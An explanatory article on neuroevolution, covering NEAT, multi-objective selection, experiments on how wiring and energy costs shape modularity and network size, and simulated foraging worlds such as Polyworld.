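# Evolving neural networks under realistic constraints: scarce resources, arms races and coordination

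## How neural networks are evolved, and what a constraint does

Neuroevolution is a method of building neural networks by variation and selection. A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections, turning inputs (such as a robot's sensor readings) into outputs (such as commands to its motors). Engineers usually set the weights by gradient descent. A training program calculates how a small change to each weight would change the network's error, then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers it. In neuroevolution, a program instead generates a population of networks, tries each one on the task, and breeds the next generation from those that did best, without calculating how each weight affects the error.

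Risto Miikkulainen's encyclopedia entry *Neuroevolution* (2022) traces the original motivation for evolving neural networks to the 1990s and to tasks with sparse feedback. In a game, for example, a player finds out only at the end whether the moves worked, and nobody can supply the correct move for every position to train on. Evolution can work from the final result alone. Researchers have since used it to design the architecture of large deep-learning networks and to model how animals adapt.

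Miikkulainen, who works at the University of Texas at Austin and the technology company Cognizant, goes further with that last use and holds that intelligent behaviour arises when evolution optimises neural networks under realistic constraints: scarce resources, a physical body, opponents that are also evolving, and tasks that need partners. To judge what evidence would support or contradict this claim, readers need to know how selection works on a network and how a constraint changes that selection.

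### One generation

The program first needs an encoding, a way to write a network down in a form the program can copy and alter. The simplest is a list of all the weights. In terms borrowed from biology, this list is the genotype, and the working network that the program builds from it is the phenotype.

The field got its first textbook in November 2025, when Miikkulainen announced the one he had written with Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang and David Ha (*neuroevolution book*, 2025). Its chapter *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* describes evolving a controller for a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross random terrain without falling over. The network receives 24 numbers (rangefinder readings, joint angles, ground contacts), passes them through two hidden layers of neurons between input and output, and returns four numbers that set the torque of four motors. At every time step the simulator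 sends the network the readings, applies the torques, advances the physics and adds to a running total of reward. The total at the end of the run is the network's fitness. Most of the reward is for distance. A complete crossing earns a little over 300 points, minus a small penalty for the torque that the motors applied, so even this standard benchmark penalizes energy use.

Once every network has a fitness, the program discards low scorers and refills the population with offspring of the high scorers. Mutation changes some weights at random. Crossover takes some weights from one parent and the rest from another. The program then scores the new generation and repeats the process until a network reaches the score the experimenter wanted.

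Some of the random terrains are easy, so a poor walker can outrank a good one by luck and be selected. Risi and colleagues therefore scored each network on its average over 16 terrains, which took sixteen times as much simulation per network. The best controller then averaged over 300 points across 100 new trials, compared with about 220 to 230 without the averaging. The researchers reported 240 to 250 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

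When a task has right answers, gradient descent tends to perform better. In the same chapter, gradient descent reached 98.9% test accuracy on MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset, compared with 98.1% for the best evolutionary method and 82.4% for a plain genetic algorithm, each in a single run. The main reasons to evolve networks are therefore tasks like the walking robot, or an interest in evolution itself.

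A difference from nature complicates that second purpose. As Risi and colleagues note in another chapter, *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, people set up neuroevolution to solve a particular problem, while biological evolution has no goal. Fitness in biology is reproductive success, but in most of these experiments it is a score the experimenter defines, which can easily contain more of the answer than they intended.

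### NEAT: growing a network from almost nothing

A plain list of weights has two weaknesses. The experimenter has to fix the number of neurons in advance, and crossover often damages the offspring. Suppose three hidden neurons do jobs A, B and C. One parent stores them in the order A, B, C and the other in the order C, B, A. The two networks behave identically, but a child that takes its first two neurons from the second parent and its last from the first is C, B, C and has lost A. A network with *n* hidden neurons can be stored in *n*! different orders.

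Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), dealt with both at once. More than two hundred later algorithms build on their method, NEAT. It stores a network as a list of connections. Each entry records the two neurons the connection joins, its weight, whether it is switched on, and its innovation number, a permanent serial number that the program assigns when that connection first appears anywhere in the population.

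Besides altering weights, mutation can add a connection between two unconnected neurons or insert a new neuron into an existing connection. Inserting a neuron disables the old connection and creates two new ones. The connection into the neuron gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so that the network's behaviour changes as little as possible at first. At crossover, the program lines up the two parents' entries by innovation number. This matches parts by shared ancestry, so the program doesn't need to analyse what they do. The child inherits each matching entry from either parent at random, and entries that only one parent has from the fitter parent.

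New structure usually makes a network worse until its weights have had time to adjust, and ordinary selection would remove it within a generation or so. NEAT protects it by sorting the population into species. The distance between two networks is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where E and D count the connections that only one of them has (E those newer than anything in the other network, D the rest), N is the size of the larger genotype, W is the average weight difference over the connections they share, and the three coefficients set how much each part matters. Networks closer than a threshold belong to the same species, and each one's fitness gets divided by the number of members. The arithmetic has a neat consequence. A species receives offspring in proportion to the sum of its members' divided fitnesses, which is just its average fitness. Thirty networks averaging 0.9 and a newcomer species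 of two averaging 0.6 would split the next generation 60 to 40.

Every run starts with networks that have no hidden neurons at all. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested how much each ingredient mattered on a control problem, keeping two poles of different lengths upright on a moving cart, by removing the ingredients one at a time:

| Version | Networks tried before a solution | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
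| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| No species (random start) | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth (ten hidden neurons throughout) | 30,239 | 80% |

The averages leave out failed runs, which makes the weaker versions look better than they are. On a harder variant, where the network does not receive the speeds of the cart and poles, NEAT needed 33,184 trials, while the best method with a fixed structure needed 169,466. One of NEAT's solutions had a single hidden neuron that tracked whether the poles were falling towards or away from each other, which was enough to balance them without working out either pole's speed.

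### Miikkulainen's thesis, and two different aims

Miikkulainen stated the thesis most directly at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in March 2021. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises the talk and lists four constraints: limited resources, body-brain co-evolution (evolving an agent's form together with its network), competitive arms races and the need for coordination. In a 2025 review in *Science*, Miikkulainen proposed that optimisation under environmental constraints unifies what neuroevolution can offer neuroscience. The accompanying post, Cognizant's *How Neuroevolution Reveals the Origins of Neural Circuit Design* (2025), adds constraints inside the brain, such as the need to limit wiring and to keep working after damage.

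The word "constraint" is used broadly. *Neuroevolution Resources*, the review's companion page, lists game bots, simulated creatures, robot duels, adaptive teams and hyenas confronting lions under its heading for biological constraints. A cap on a bot's aim and a hostile robot that keeps improving have little in common except that both make the agent's task harder.

In their textbook, Risi and colleagues advise placing as few constraints as possible on an artificial agent if the aim is to make it as capable as possible, so that evolution has the most room. Natural constraints are useful when the aim is a believable agent, one that moves and reacts as animals or people do, because they steer the search towards the solutions that nature found. Their main examples are simulated creatures whose bodies and brains evolve together, and the BotPrize, a contest in which video-game bots try to pass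 for human players.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the thesis, that constraints produce intelligence, if removing constraints gives the most powerful agents. It is compatible with a weaker form, that constraints explain why evolved behaviour looks the way it does. The strong form requires at least some constraints to raise ability, and whether any can do so depends on how they affect selection.

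Stephanie Forrest, who spoke after Miikkulainen at the workshop, gave another reason for caution. Millhouse and colleagues report that she listed features of biological evolution that software still mostly lacks, including open-endedness, random drift and major transitions (when simpler units join into a new kind of individual, as cells do to form an organism). Realistic constraints might therefore matter a great deal and still be far from enough.

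### Three ways a constraint acts

**A constraint removes options.** A body with two legs cannot roll, and a bot with a cap on its accuracy cannot hit every shot. Removing options can help evolution because a smaller set of solutions can be easier to search. The best solution in the smaller set is at most as good as the best in the full set, but evolution rarely finds the best in the full set anyway. NEAT, for example, starts with small networks and lets them grow. A version that started with ten hidden neurons failed in four runs out of five, even though such a network can do whatever a smaller one can by setting the spare weights to zero. The small start is an engineer's choice that isn't meant to be realistic, and NEAT loosens the limit as the network grows, so the result shows only that a restriction can improve the solutions evolution finds.

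**It subtracts a cost.** All options stay open, but some become expensive:

F = performance − λ × cost

Here F is fitness and λ (lambda) sets how much performance one unit of cost is worth. Suppose one network scores 0.90 at a cost of 10 and another scores 0.80 at a cost of 2. Their fitnesses are 0.90 − 10λ and 0.80 − 2λ, which are equal at λ = 0.0125. Below that value the first network is fitter, and above it the second is, although neither network has changed. Whether a cost makes evolution favour lower-cost networks therefore depends partly on λ, so experimenters who report this result should also show what happens at other values.

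Stanley and Miikkulainen avoided a penalty on network size because nobody knows beforehand how large the penalty should be. Problems differ in how much structure they need, and a wrong guess can lead evolution to results the designer didn't intend.

A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose a third network scores 0.84 at a cost of 6, so that it costs less than the first and scores higher than the second. No λ selects it, because the first network beats it whenever λ is below 0.015 and the second beats it whenever λ is above 0.01, and these ranges together cover every value. Beume (2012) explains in a lecture on optimisation with several objectives that where the trade-off curve bends inwards, a weighted sum finds only the solutions at its ends.

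The usual remedy is to treat performance and cost as separate objectives. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the three networks above dominates another, so all three belong to the Pareto front, the set of solutions that no other solution dominates. A network scoring 0.75 at a cost of 5 would not belong, because the second network has a higher score and a lower cost.

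Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, turned this into a selection procedure called NSGA-II. Each generation, it pools the parents with an equal number of offspring and ranks them. Solutions that no other dominates get the first rank and are set aside, those that nothing left in the pool dominates get the second, and so on until every solution has a rank. NSGA-II then fills the next generation rank by rank. If the last rank admitted has more solutions than there are places left, it chooses the least crowded ones first. It measures crowding by the gap between a solution's two neighbours on each objective, and treats the gap as infinite for solutions at either end of the range. The run produces a range of networks, from those that use few resources and perform poorly to those that use more and perform well.

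For an engineer, this is plainly better than guessing λ. But an animal's surroundings determine how much using energy counts against it, so someone modelling animals must eventually decide which part of the front corresponds to that penalty.

**It makes fitness depend on other evolving agents.** Suppose a prey network always swerves left and escapes nine times in ten from predators that charge straight ahead. A few dozen generations later, the predators have evolved to cut off the left side, and the same network escapes only twice in ten. Fitness also depends on partners. Waiting for help is a good policy only in a population where help comes, which is the difficulty in simulations of hyenas driving lions from a kill.

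Opponents and partners keep changing the agent's task, without removing or penalizing anything the agent could do, so the strong reading of the thesis is most likely to hold here. Fitness is also least informative here, because a score may rise only because the opponents got worse, and it can stay flat while both sides steadily improve.

A real constraint can belong to more than one of these. For example, an experimenter can limit energy by subtracting the energy an agent uses from its score, by letting the agent die when its reserves run out, or by having agents eat from a common supply, so that each one's chances depend on how much its neighbours eat. All three are called limited energy, but there is no reason to expect the same behaviour from them.

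### What counts as intelligent behaviour

The Santa Fe speakers disagreed on how to define intelligence. Forrest doubted that a proper definition was possible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed "know what to do when you don't know what to do" and distinguished this from mere competence, which insect larvae have. David Krakauer, the institute's president, was more willing to call skill in a narrow domain intelligent.

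Most neuroevolution experiments use something close to Krakauer's view, in which behaviour counts as intelligent if it solves a problem the agent faces and nobody programmed it in directly. Researchers measure this in several ways, which need not agree. The most common measure is the fitness score itself, such as games won, distance covered or survival rate. A better one is performance in conditions that the network never met while evolving. In the harder pole-balancing task, a controller counted as a solution only if it coped with at least 200 of 625 new starting positions. Miikkulainen, Risi and colleagues (2026), in the conference tutorial *Evolution of Neural Networks*, go further and change the physics. In their example, a game in which the agent steers a ball through gaps between pipes, they alter gravity, drag and the force of each flap beyond the range used in evolution. In one such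 run, a network with a separate module for reading the context got past 21 pipes without a collision, while a version without that module got past 16 and hit five.

Showing that behaviour is lifelike requires different evidence. Either people judge the agents without knowing which are artificial, or field biologists compare the evolved behaviour with that of real animals. With either method, people can read too much into the behaviour. In the workshop's opening talk, Melanie Mitchell warned against "wishful mnemonics", names for a program's behaviour that assume what needs to be shown, such as saying that a program "reads" when it extracts information from text. Researchers use such names for evolved agents too, writing that prey "bait" a predator, for example, when the network has a few inputs and nobody has shown that it represents the predator's expectations.

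### Neuroevolution in 2026

Most classic experiments used small networks and small populations (150 in most of the original NEAT tests), but graphics processors have since made larger experiments practical. *Beyond Speedups* (2026) compared evolutionary algorithms on neuroevolution tasks with populations of 128 to 8,192, giving each run ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. *Tensor-Accelerated Eager Multi-Resolution Grids for Evolving Large-Scale Substrates* (2026) tested a descendant of NEAT in which a small evolved network lays out the connections of a large one. It reports a nearly hundredfold speedup at one of the finer resolutions tested, though on a toy problem with four input patterns. The largest jump in scale came from evolution strategies, a simpler relative of these methods without crossover or species. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes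 the method, it adds random noise to all the parameters many times over, scores each noisy copy, and moves the original towards an average of the changes, weighted by score. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), including Miikkulainen, used it to adjust every parameter of language models with billions of parameters, which most researchers had thought too many for this approach. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression reaching a target number, Miikkulainen and colleagues report an accuracy of 36%, against 18% and 21% for two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. Those models had no body to move, no energy to find and no evolving rivals, so the result is evidence about how far evolutionary search can scale but does not test the thesis about constraints.

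## When neurons and connections cost energy

Large brains use a lot of energy and can have other drawbacks. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* describes an experiment in which male guppies with bigger brains had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and others that linked learning to lower fecundity in cabbage white butterflies and shorter lives in bumblebees. Most neuroevolution experiments don't penalize networks for their size. A network with a hundred useless neurons scores the same as one without them, so selection does nothing to remove them. Experimenters can change this by penalizing neurons, connections or, as in the Genesis simulation, the genome.

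To see what a charge per neuron does to the best size, take an invented case in which a network of *n* neurons earns a benefit of 1 − e^(−n/10). The first few neurons help a great deal, later ones add less and less, and the benefit never quite reaches 1. If every neuron costs *c*, fitness is

F(n) = 1 − e^(−n/10) − cn

One more neuron adds about e^(−n/10)/10 to the benefit. It pays for itself as long as this is more than *c*, so the best size is where the two are equal:

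n = 10 ln(1/(10c))

At c = 0.01, the best network has about 23 neurons, which provide 90% of the maximum benefit. At c = 0.05, it has 7 and gets half the maximum. At c = 0.1 or above, even the first neuron uses more energy than it brings in, so the best network has none.

A harder task can favour either a larger or a smaller network. Suppose the agent needs twice as many neurons for the same benefit, so that the benefit is 1 − e^(−n/20) and the best size is 20 ln(1/(20c)). At c = 0.01 the best size rises from 23 to 32. At c = 0.04 it falls from 9 to 4, because additional neurons soon add too little benefit to offset their energy penalty. The harder task favours a larger network only when c is below 0.025. Whether a demanding environment makes brains larger therefore depends on the energy penalty per neuron.

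### Charging for connections

Connections between neurons take material to build and maintain, use energy, and delay the signals they carry. The material, energy and delay all increase with the number and length of the connections. Since Ramón y Cajal in 1899, neuroscientists have suspected that pressure to save on wiring makes brains modular as a side effect, with many connections inside each group of neurons and few between groups.

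Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, ran the first evolutionary test of this idea. Their networks received input from a simulated retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each half counted as objects, and the network had to output "true" only when both halves contained an object. Performance was the share of all 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. A network can solve this task by classifying each half separately and then combining the two results, but the score does not reward this approach.

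Clune and colleagues used NSGA-II to evolve populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. They ran 50 trials with selection for performance alone and 50 with connection cost as a second objective. The networks had up to 14 hidden neurons in three layers. In each generation, a network had a 20% chance of gaining a connection and a 20% chance of losing one, and its weights could also change slightly. The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, calculated after the program moved the hidden neurons to the positions that minimized it.

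An animal's survival presumably depends more on what its brain does than on how much wiring it contains. Clune and colleagues therefore counted the connection cost in only 25% of selection decisions, chosen at random, and selected on performance alone in the rest. The result held when they varied this percentage, even when they counted the cost every time.

To measure modularity they used a standard quantity called Q. A program divides the network into modules, counts the connections that fall inside them, and subtracts the number that would fall inside by chance. In its basic form, which ignores the direction of connections,

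Q = Σ [ l/m − (d/2m)² ]

where the sum runs over the modules, *m* is the number of connections in the whole network, *l* is the number inside the module, and *d* is the number of connection ends attached to the module's neurons. The program searches for the division that makes Q as large as possible. For example, take two triangles of neurons joined by a single connection. There are seven connections, three of them inside each triangle, and seven connection ends attached to each triangle, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six neurons in one module gives a Q of zero.

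The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. Q alone is weak evidence, though, because networks with little wiring tend to score higher whether or not they do anything useful, a tendency Clune and colleagues also saw in randomly generated networks. The modules' functions are more convincing evidence. In 56% of the runs with a cost, the best division of the network put the left and right pixels in different modules. In 39%, the network contained one neuron that gave the correct answer for the left half on every pattern and another that did so for the right. Neither result occurred in any run without the cost.

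The networks penalized for their wiring also did better at the task, with perfect median performance compared with 98% for networks selected on performance alone. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the strong form of Miikkulainen's thesis, because a constraint taken from biology improved performance.

To find out why, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout this range, including non-modular, high-cost ones, so selecting for performance alone does not favour modules. But the high-performing networks with the lowest cost were modular. Without selection for low cost, populations often stayed in a high-cost region where the search never found the best solutions. Selecting for low cost drove them out of that region. Lower-cost networks also have fewer weights to tune.

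Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Using a random number instead of the connection cost as the second objective did not give the same benefit, so the gain did not come merely from having two objectives. In the other control, mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, but this produced neither sparser networks nor modules, apparently because selection restored connections as fast as mutation removed them.

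The gain in performance was still only two percentage points, on a task that can be split into two halves. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that can't be split this way, in which networks had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Penalizing connections raised modularity there too, but to a lower level.

The connection cost made a much larger difference when networks had to adapt to a new task. Clune and colleagues collected 50 perfect networks of each kind, which took 110 runs with the cost and 320 without. They then changed the task from detecting objects on both sides to detecting an object on either side. The networks with a connection cost, which still applied after the change, needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, and the others needed 65. When the task changed in the opposite direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5. A network with one module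 per side adapts faster because it can keep both modules and change only how it combines their outputs. The result is limited, however, because the new task had exactly the same subtasks as the old one.

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) confirmed the effect on other problems and found that the cost also produces hierarchy, or modules built from smaller modules. The main task was a three-layer logic problem that combines eight inputs in pairs with AND, combines those results in pairs with XOR (true when exactly one of the two is true), and joins the last two with AND. Networks with a connection cost tended to contain neurons that computed these intermediate results, while networks without one mixed all the inputs in the first layer.

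Because modularity and hierarchy usually increase together, Mengistu and colleagues added a treatment that penalized connections but also selected against modularity. The resulting networks were no more modular than those evolved for performance alone, but they were still more hierarchical and adapted faster to a new problem.

That leaves sparsity, or having few connections, as a possible cause of the faster adaptation. A sparse network has less for mutation to fix, however it is organised. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity might explain some or all of the benefit, and their experiments do not separate it from the other two properties.

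### Changing goals as a rival explanation

Before these experiments, the leading explanation of modularity was Kashtan and Alon's 2005 proposal, which did not involve energy use. They proposed that modules evolve because the environment keeps requiring the same sub-tasks in new combinations. In their simulations, networks became modular when their goal switched back and forth, but not when it stayed fixed.

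A small calculation from *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) shows how switching can do this. A system has two inputs and two outputs. The first goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1), and the second is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). Let the first output be *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second. The first goal then requires *a* + *b* = 1, which many mixtures satisfy, such as half of each input. The second requires *a* − *b* = 1. Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 satisfy both, so the first output does not depend on the second input. By the same reasoning, the second output does not depend on the first input. A population under one goal can settle anywhere on that goal's line of solutions, but each switch moves it towards the other line, and it ends up near the modular solution, where the two lines cross.

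The mechanism works only if the goals share parts. If no separated system could have met the second goal, switching between goals would have pushed the population toward a different structure.

There is some support from nature. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) found that bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks, according to Clune and colleagues. They add that nobody knows how many natural environments change in the required way, or whether they change often enough for the effect to matter.

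Clune and colleagues also compared the two explanations on the retina task. With a fixed goal, the connection cost produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective rate, and significantly more than when the goal changed slowly. Combining the two produced the most modularity. The connection cost therefore works in a wider range of conditions, and the two explanations are compatible.

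The chapter *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?*, in the textbook by Miikkulainen and his co-authors, concludes that modularity evolves primarily because of wiring length and that the need to adapt then strengthens it. This order is plausible because modules can speed up adaptation only once they exist, and pressure to shorten wiring can produce them from the start. But in the simulations, either pressure was enough by itself to produce modules. Which came first in real brains depends on how strong each pressure was in nature, which the retina experiments do not measure.

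*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposes a third explanation for modularity, which requires neither a wiring cost nor changing goals. It studies gene networks in which one genotype has to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of the same body. Modules let evolution add a new pattern without disturbing the old ones. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner think this explanation suits traits such as the body plans of animals and plants, where the demands of the environment don't keep changing.

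Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, tested whether modules evolve simply because they process information better, and found that they did not. In earlier work with McNally, Tosh had built networks of 145 neurons by hand, and a modular design slightly outperformed the non-modular ones. Tosh then let evolution switch individual connections on and off in networks of that size. After 10,000 generations, the networks were no more modular than randomly rewired versions of themselves. Modules also failed to evolve when Tosh started with no connections, prevented lost connections from returning, changed the task or enlarged the network. Evolution by small steps always stopped at a non-modular solution that no small step could improve. A route to the modular design did appear viable when whole blocks of the network could duplicate.

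This fits the results on the retina task, where good modular networks also existed but selection for performance alone did not lead to them. With the connection cost, evolution moved through networks it would otherwise have passed over.

### Do changing environments make brains larger?

Biologists have two main accounts of how brain size depends on the environment. The cognitive buffer hypothesis is that larger brains evolved because they help animals cope with changing conditions, such as seasons. The expensive brain hypothesis is that a species can evolve a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less in other organs. If so, seasons that make food harder to get should keep brains small.

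Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, compared the two in a simulated foraging task. Each agent moved around a 20 × 20 grid with ten edible and ten poisonous items, distinguished by colour. It gained one unit of energy for each edible item it ate and lost one for each poisonous item. An episode lasted 100 steps and had one to four seasons, and the colours that marked food changed with the season. NEAT evolved the networks for 400 generations. In each generation, the agents first trained for 1,000 episodes, adjusting their weights with the reinforcement-learning method PPO. Their offspring did not inherit what they learned.

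In half the experiments, every agent used the same amount of energy per step. In the other half, the amount was proportional to the size of the agent's network, measured as the number of connections plus non-input neurons. A network of the starting size, 254, used one unit of energy per episode, the value of one edible item. A network twice as large used two units.

When larger networks used no extra energy, networks grew about equally in all four environments, so seasons alone had no detectable effect. When larger networks used more energy, networks tended to be smaller in environments with more seasons (a rank correlation of −0.43), and those that evolved with four seasons were significantly smaller than those that evolved with one or two. This contradicts the cognitive buffer hypothesis, at least for this task. This energy use also made networks smaller in every environment without significantly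 reducing the food they gathered.

In this experiment, unlike the retina experiments, an energy penalty saved resources without raising ability. The experiment tested only penalties of zero and one unit per episode, so it does not show how large the penalty could get before foraging suffered.

Heesom-Green and colleagues read the result as support for the expensive brain hypothesis, reasoning that seasons reduced the harvest and a smaller harvest could not sustain a large network. A statistical analysis attributed the shrinkage to the lower food intake. One difficulty with this reading is that no agent could starve. The researchers had left out a limited energy reserve because, in earlier work by Hallauer and Nitschke, agents that ran out of energy died early, which gave agents without energy costs more time to perform. Energy use therefore only lowered an agent's score.

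Selection was by rank, and the top 10% reproduced. If a bad season takes two units from every network, the ranking stays the same and large networks are no less likely to reproduce. Seasons favour small networks only if an extra connection brings in less additional food in the seasonal world than in the stable one, as each extra neuron did in the invented example when the task became harder and neurons used a lot of energy. That effect concerns how much food a connection brings in, whereas the expensive brain hypothesis concerns whether an animal can get enough energy to maintain its brain. The statistical analysis doesn't resolve this either, since larger networks may have gathered more food because they were larger.

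In the same study, Heesom-Green and colleagues measured how evenly each network balanced separate modules against short paths between all its neurons, and this balance improved over the generations. To test whether selection for good foraging was responsible, they ran evolution again with fitness assigned at random, a check that would be useful in other work on network structure. Networks of a given size mostly had the same structure as before, so in this task structure seems to have resulted from size and the way mutation worked.

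### Large networks first, changing worlds later

Some birds in variable environments have large brains, which seems to favour the cognitive buffer hypothesis. But large brains may have evolved first in stable environments and then helped birds settle in variable ones. Fristoe and colleagues reported in 2017 that increases in birds' relative brain size typically came before the move into more variable habitats.

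Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026), in *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, tested this possibility by giving populations different histories. The world was smaller, a grid of 10 × 10 cells with ten edible and ten poisonous items, and the agent saw the colours in a 7 × 7 window along with its own location and its last reward. Energy use per step was

E = 0.01 × N/N₀

where N is the size of the network and N₀ its size in the first generation. As before, a network of the original size spent the value of one food item per episode.

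Every episode in the changing world had four seasons of 25 steps each. In the predictable version, each season kept its own colours, so an agent could learn them once and reuse that knowledge whenever the season returned. In the unpredictable version, the program picked new colours at every change of season, so what the agent had learned about the previous colours became useless or even harmful.

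Agents therefore had to learn during their lives, and the experiment used a simpler method than PPO for this, closer to what neurons are thought to do. Each connection keeps a trace, *e*, of how active the neurons at its two ends have recently been together:

e ← τe + (activity of first neuron × activity of second neuron)

w ← w + Rηe

Here *w* is the weight, τ sets how slowly the trace fades, η is the connection's learning rate, and R is the current reward minus its recent average. If an agent eats a yellow item and the reward is better than usual, the connections that were active just before become stronger, whereas they become weaker if the item was poisonous. Evolution set each connection's starting weight and learning settings, and offspring did not inherit the learned changes. Each agent went through ten separate trials of 100 episodes, and only the last 50 episodes of each trial counted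 towards fitness.

Populations of 150 evolved for 1,100 generations, with 20 runs for each condition. Some had four seasons from the start. Others started in a stable world with one season, then either switched suddenly to four or gained one season every hundred generations until they had four. The table compares the populations that started in a stable world with those that had four seasons throughout.

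| History | Predictable seasons | Unpredictable seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, then a sudden switch | Larger networks, no difference in food gathered | Larger networks, more food gathered |
| Stable, then a gradual change | No significant difference in size or food | Larger networks, more food gathered |

This evidence suggests that large networks in changing environments mostly result from earlier evolution in stable ones. Networks that evolved in changing environments from the start tended to shrink. Those moved from a stable environment to a changing one also shrank, but were still larger at the end.

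Networks hardly grew in the stable world, where the correlation between generation and size was only 0.037. The difference in size arose mainly because networks shrank in the seasonal worlds and stayed roughly the same in the stable one. The larger networks were also shrinking after the switch, so they might have lost some of their lead in a longer run.

The advantage under unpredictable seasons is also hard to attribute to network size alone. Populations from the stable world had spent their first generations on an easier version of the task, in which the colours stayed the same, and may have evolved better learning rates there. If so, the stable world served as a stepping stone to more complex behaviour. Giving some populations extra connections at the start, without the easy early generations, would help separate the two explanations.

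Here too, food gathered differs from fitness, because it leaves out the energy the network used. If a larger network finds half an item more per episode but uses an extra item's worth of energy, it forages better but reproduces less. This may be why populations that lived with unpredictable seasons from the start did not evolve the larger networks that foraged better under those conditions.

### The cost of large brains in groups

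All of these agents foraged alone. The social brain hypothesis holds that primates and other mammals evolved larger brains to meet the demands of life in larger groups. *The Cost of Big Brains in Groups* (Nagar, Furman and Nitschke, 2019) applied this idea to groups of simulated robots and looked for conditions in which larger networks evolve without making the group worse at its task. Evidence from animals is mixed. *Shrunken Social Brains?* (Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues, 2021) pointed to cases where brains shrank as groups grew, and used a minimal model to study how social interaction contributes to the complexity of neural activity.

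When neurons use energy, companions can favor either smaller or larger networks. A partner who finds food or gives warning does work that an agent's own neurons would otherwise have to do, so those neurons become less useful and the best network size falls. A partner who may cheat, or whose next move the agent has to anticipate, can make additional neurons more useful. Predicting which effect will occur requires knowing what the companions do, not just how many there are.

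## Worlds where agents must find food to reproduce

In the experiments on seasons and brain size, no agent could starve, and the program ranked all the agents at the end of each generation. Other researchers use neither ranking nor separate generations. Their agents live in a simulated world where every step uses energy and food restores it. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and one with enough to spare can reproduce at any time, so networks that lead their agents to food leave more copies.

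The state of the world also carries over from parents to offspring. Food that one agent eats is no longer available to its neighbours, and a child usually starts life next to its parent, in the surroundings the parent has left. A population can therefore ruin its world for its descendants, which cannot happen when the program resets the world for each generation.

### One agent's energy budget

*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes one such world, a grid of 100 × 100 cells with up to 2,500 agents. Each agent starts with 65 units of energy. It loses 0.1 units at each time step and another 1 unit if it does anything other than stay idle. Eating a plant restores 20 units, and an agent can store up to 200. An agent dies when its energy falls below zero. From the age of 100 steps, an agent with at least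 85 units can use 30 of them to produce a child, as long as the population is below its limit. The child appears beside its parent and inherits a copy of the parent's network, with a little random noise added to the weights.

An agent that acts at every step uses 1.1 units per step. Without food, it dies at its 60th step. It needs three plants to reach the age of 100, and seven to have the 85 units for reproduction by then. After that, it has to find a plant about every 18 steps to break even. Saving the 30 units for a child takes about 129 steps if it finds a plant every 15 steps, but about 53 if it finds one every 12. Because the agent must first replace the units it uses at each step, finding food 25% more often gives it 2.4 times as many children, so selection can be strong even without an explicit measure of performance.

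An agent that stays still uses more energy than it gains, even though staying still takes less energy than moving. A plant appears on an empty cell with probability 0.003 per step, so an agent waiting on one cell would wait 333 steps on average and use 33 units of energy for a plant worth 20.

Researchers call a rule like the 85-unit threshold a minimal criterion. An agent must meet it to reproduce, and those that do are not ranked. Researchers hope this preserves more variety than ranking would, since mediocre foragers can reproduce too. How well this works depends on the rule. In the world just described, better foragers still outbreed the others because they reach the threshold more often. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) found that results are sensitive to how strict the criterion is, and warned that researchers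 can easily overlook this when the criterion is only implicit in the rules of the world.

### Polyworld

Yaeger described an early example, Polyworld, in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994). Its agents move around a flat surface and see a strip of coloured pixels. Their networks control seven behaviours: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, adjusting the field of view and lighting up part of the body. Each behaviour uses energy, and so does every neuron and connection. Two agents produce a child if they overlap while both are trying to mate, and each parent gives the child part of its energy. A dead agent turns into food, so agents can live by killing and eating one another.

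Agents with random neural networks often failed to sustain a population. Until births could replace deaths, Yaeger's program added new agents, often the offspring of those that scored best on eating, mating, moving and living long. After that, selection depended only on survival, but in many runs the designer's score had helped the population become self-sustaining.

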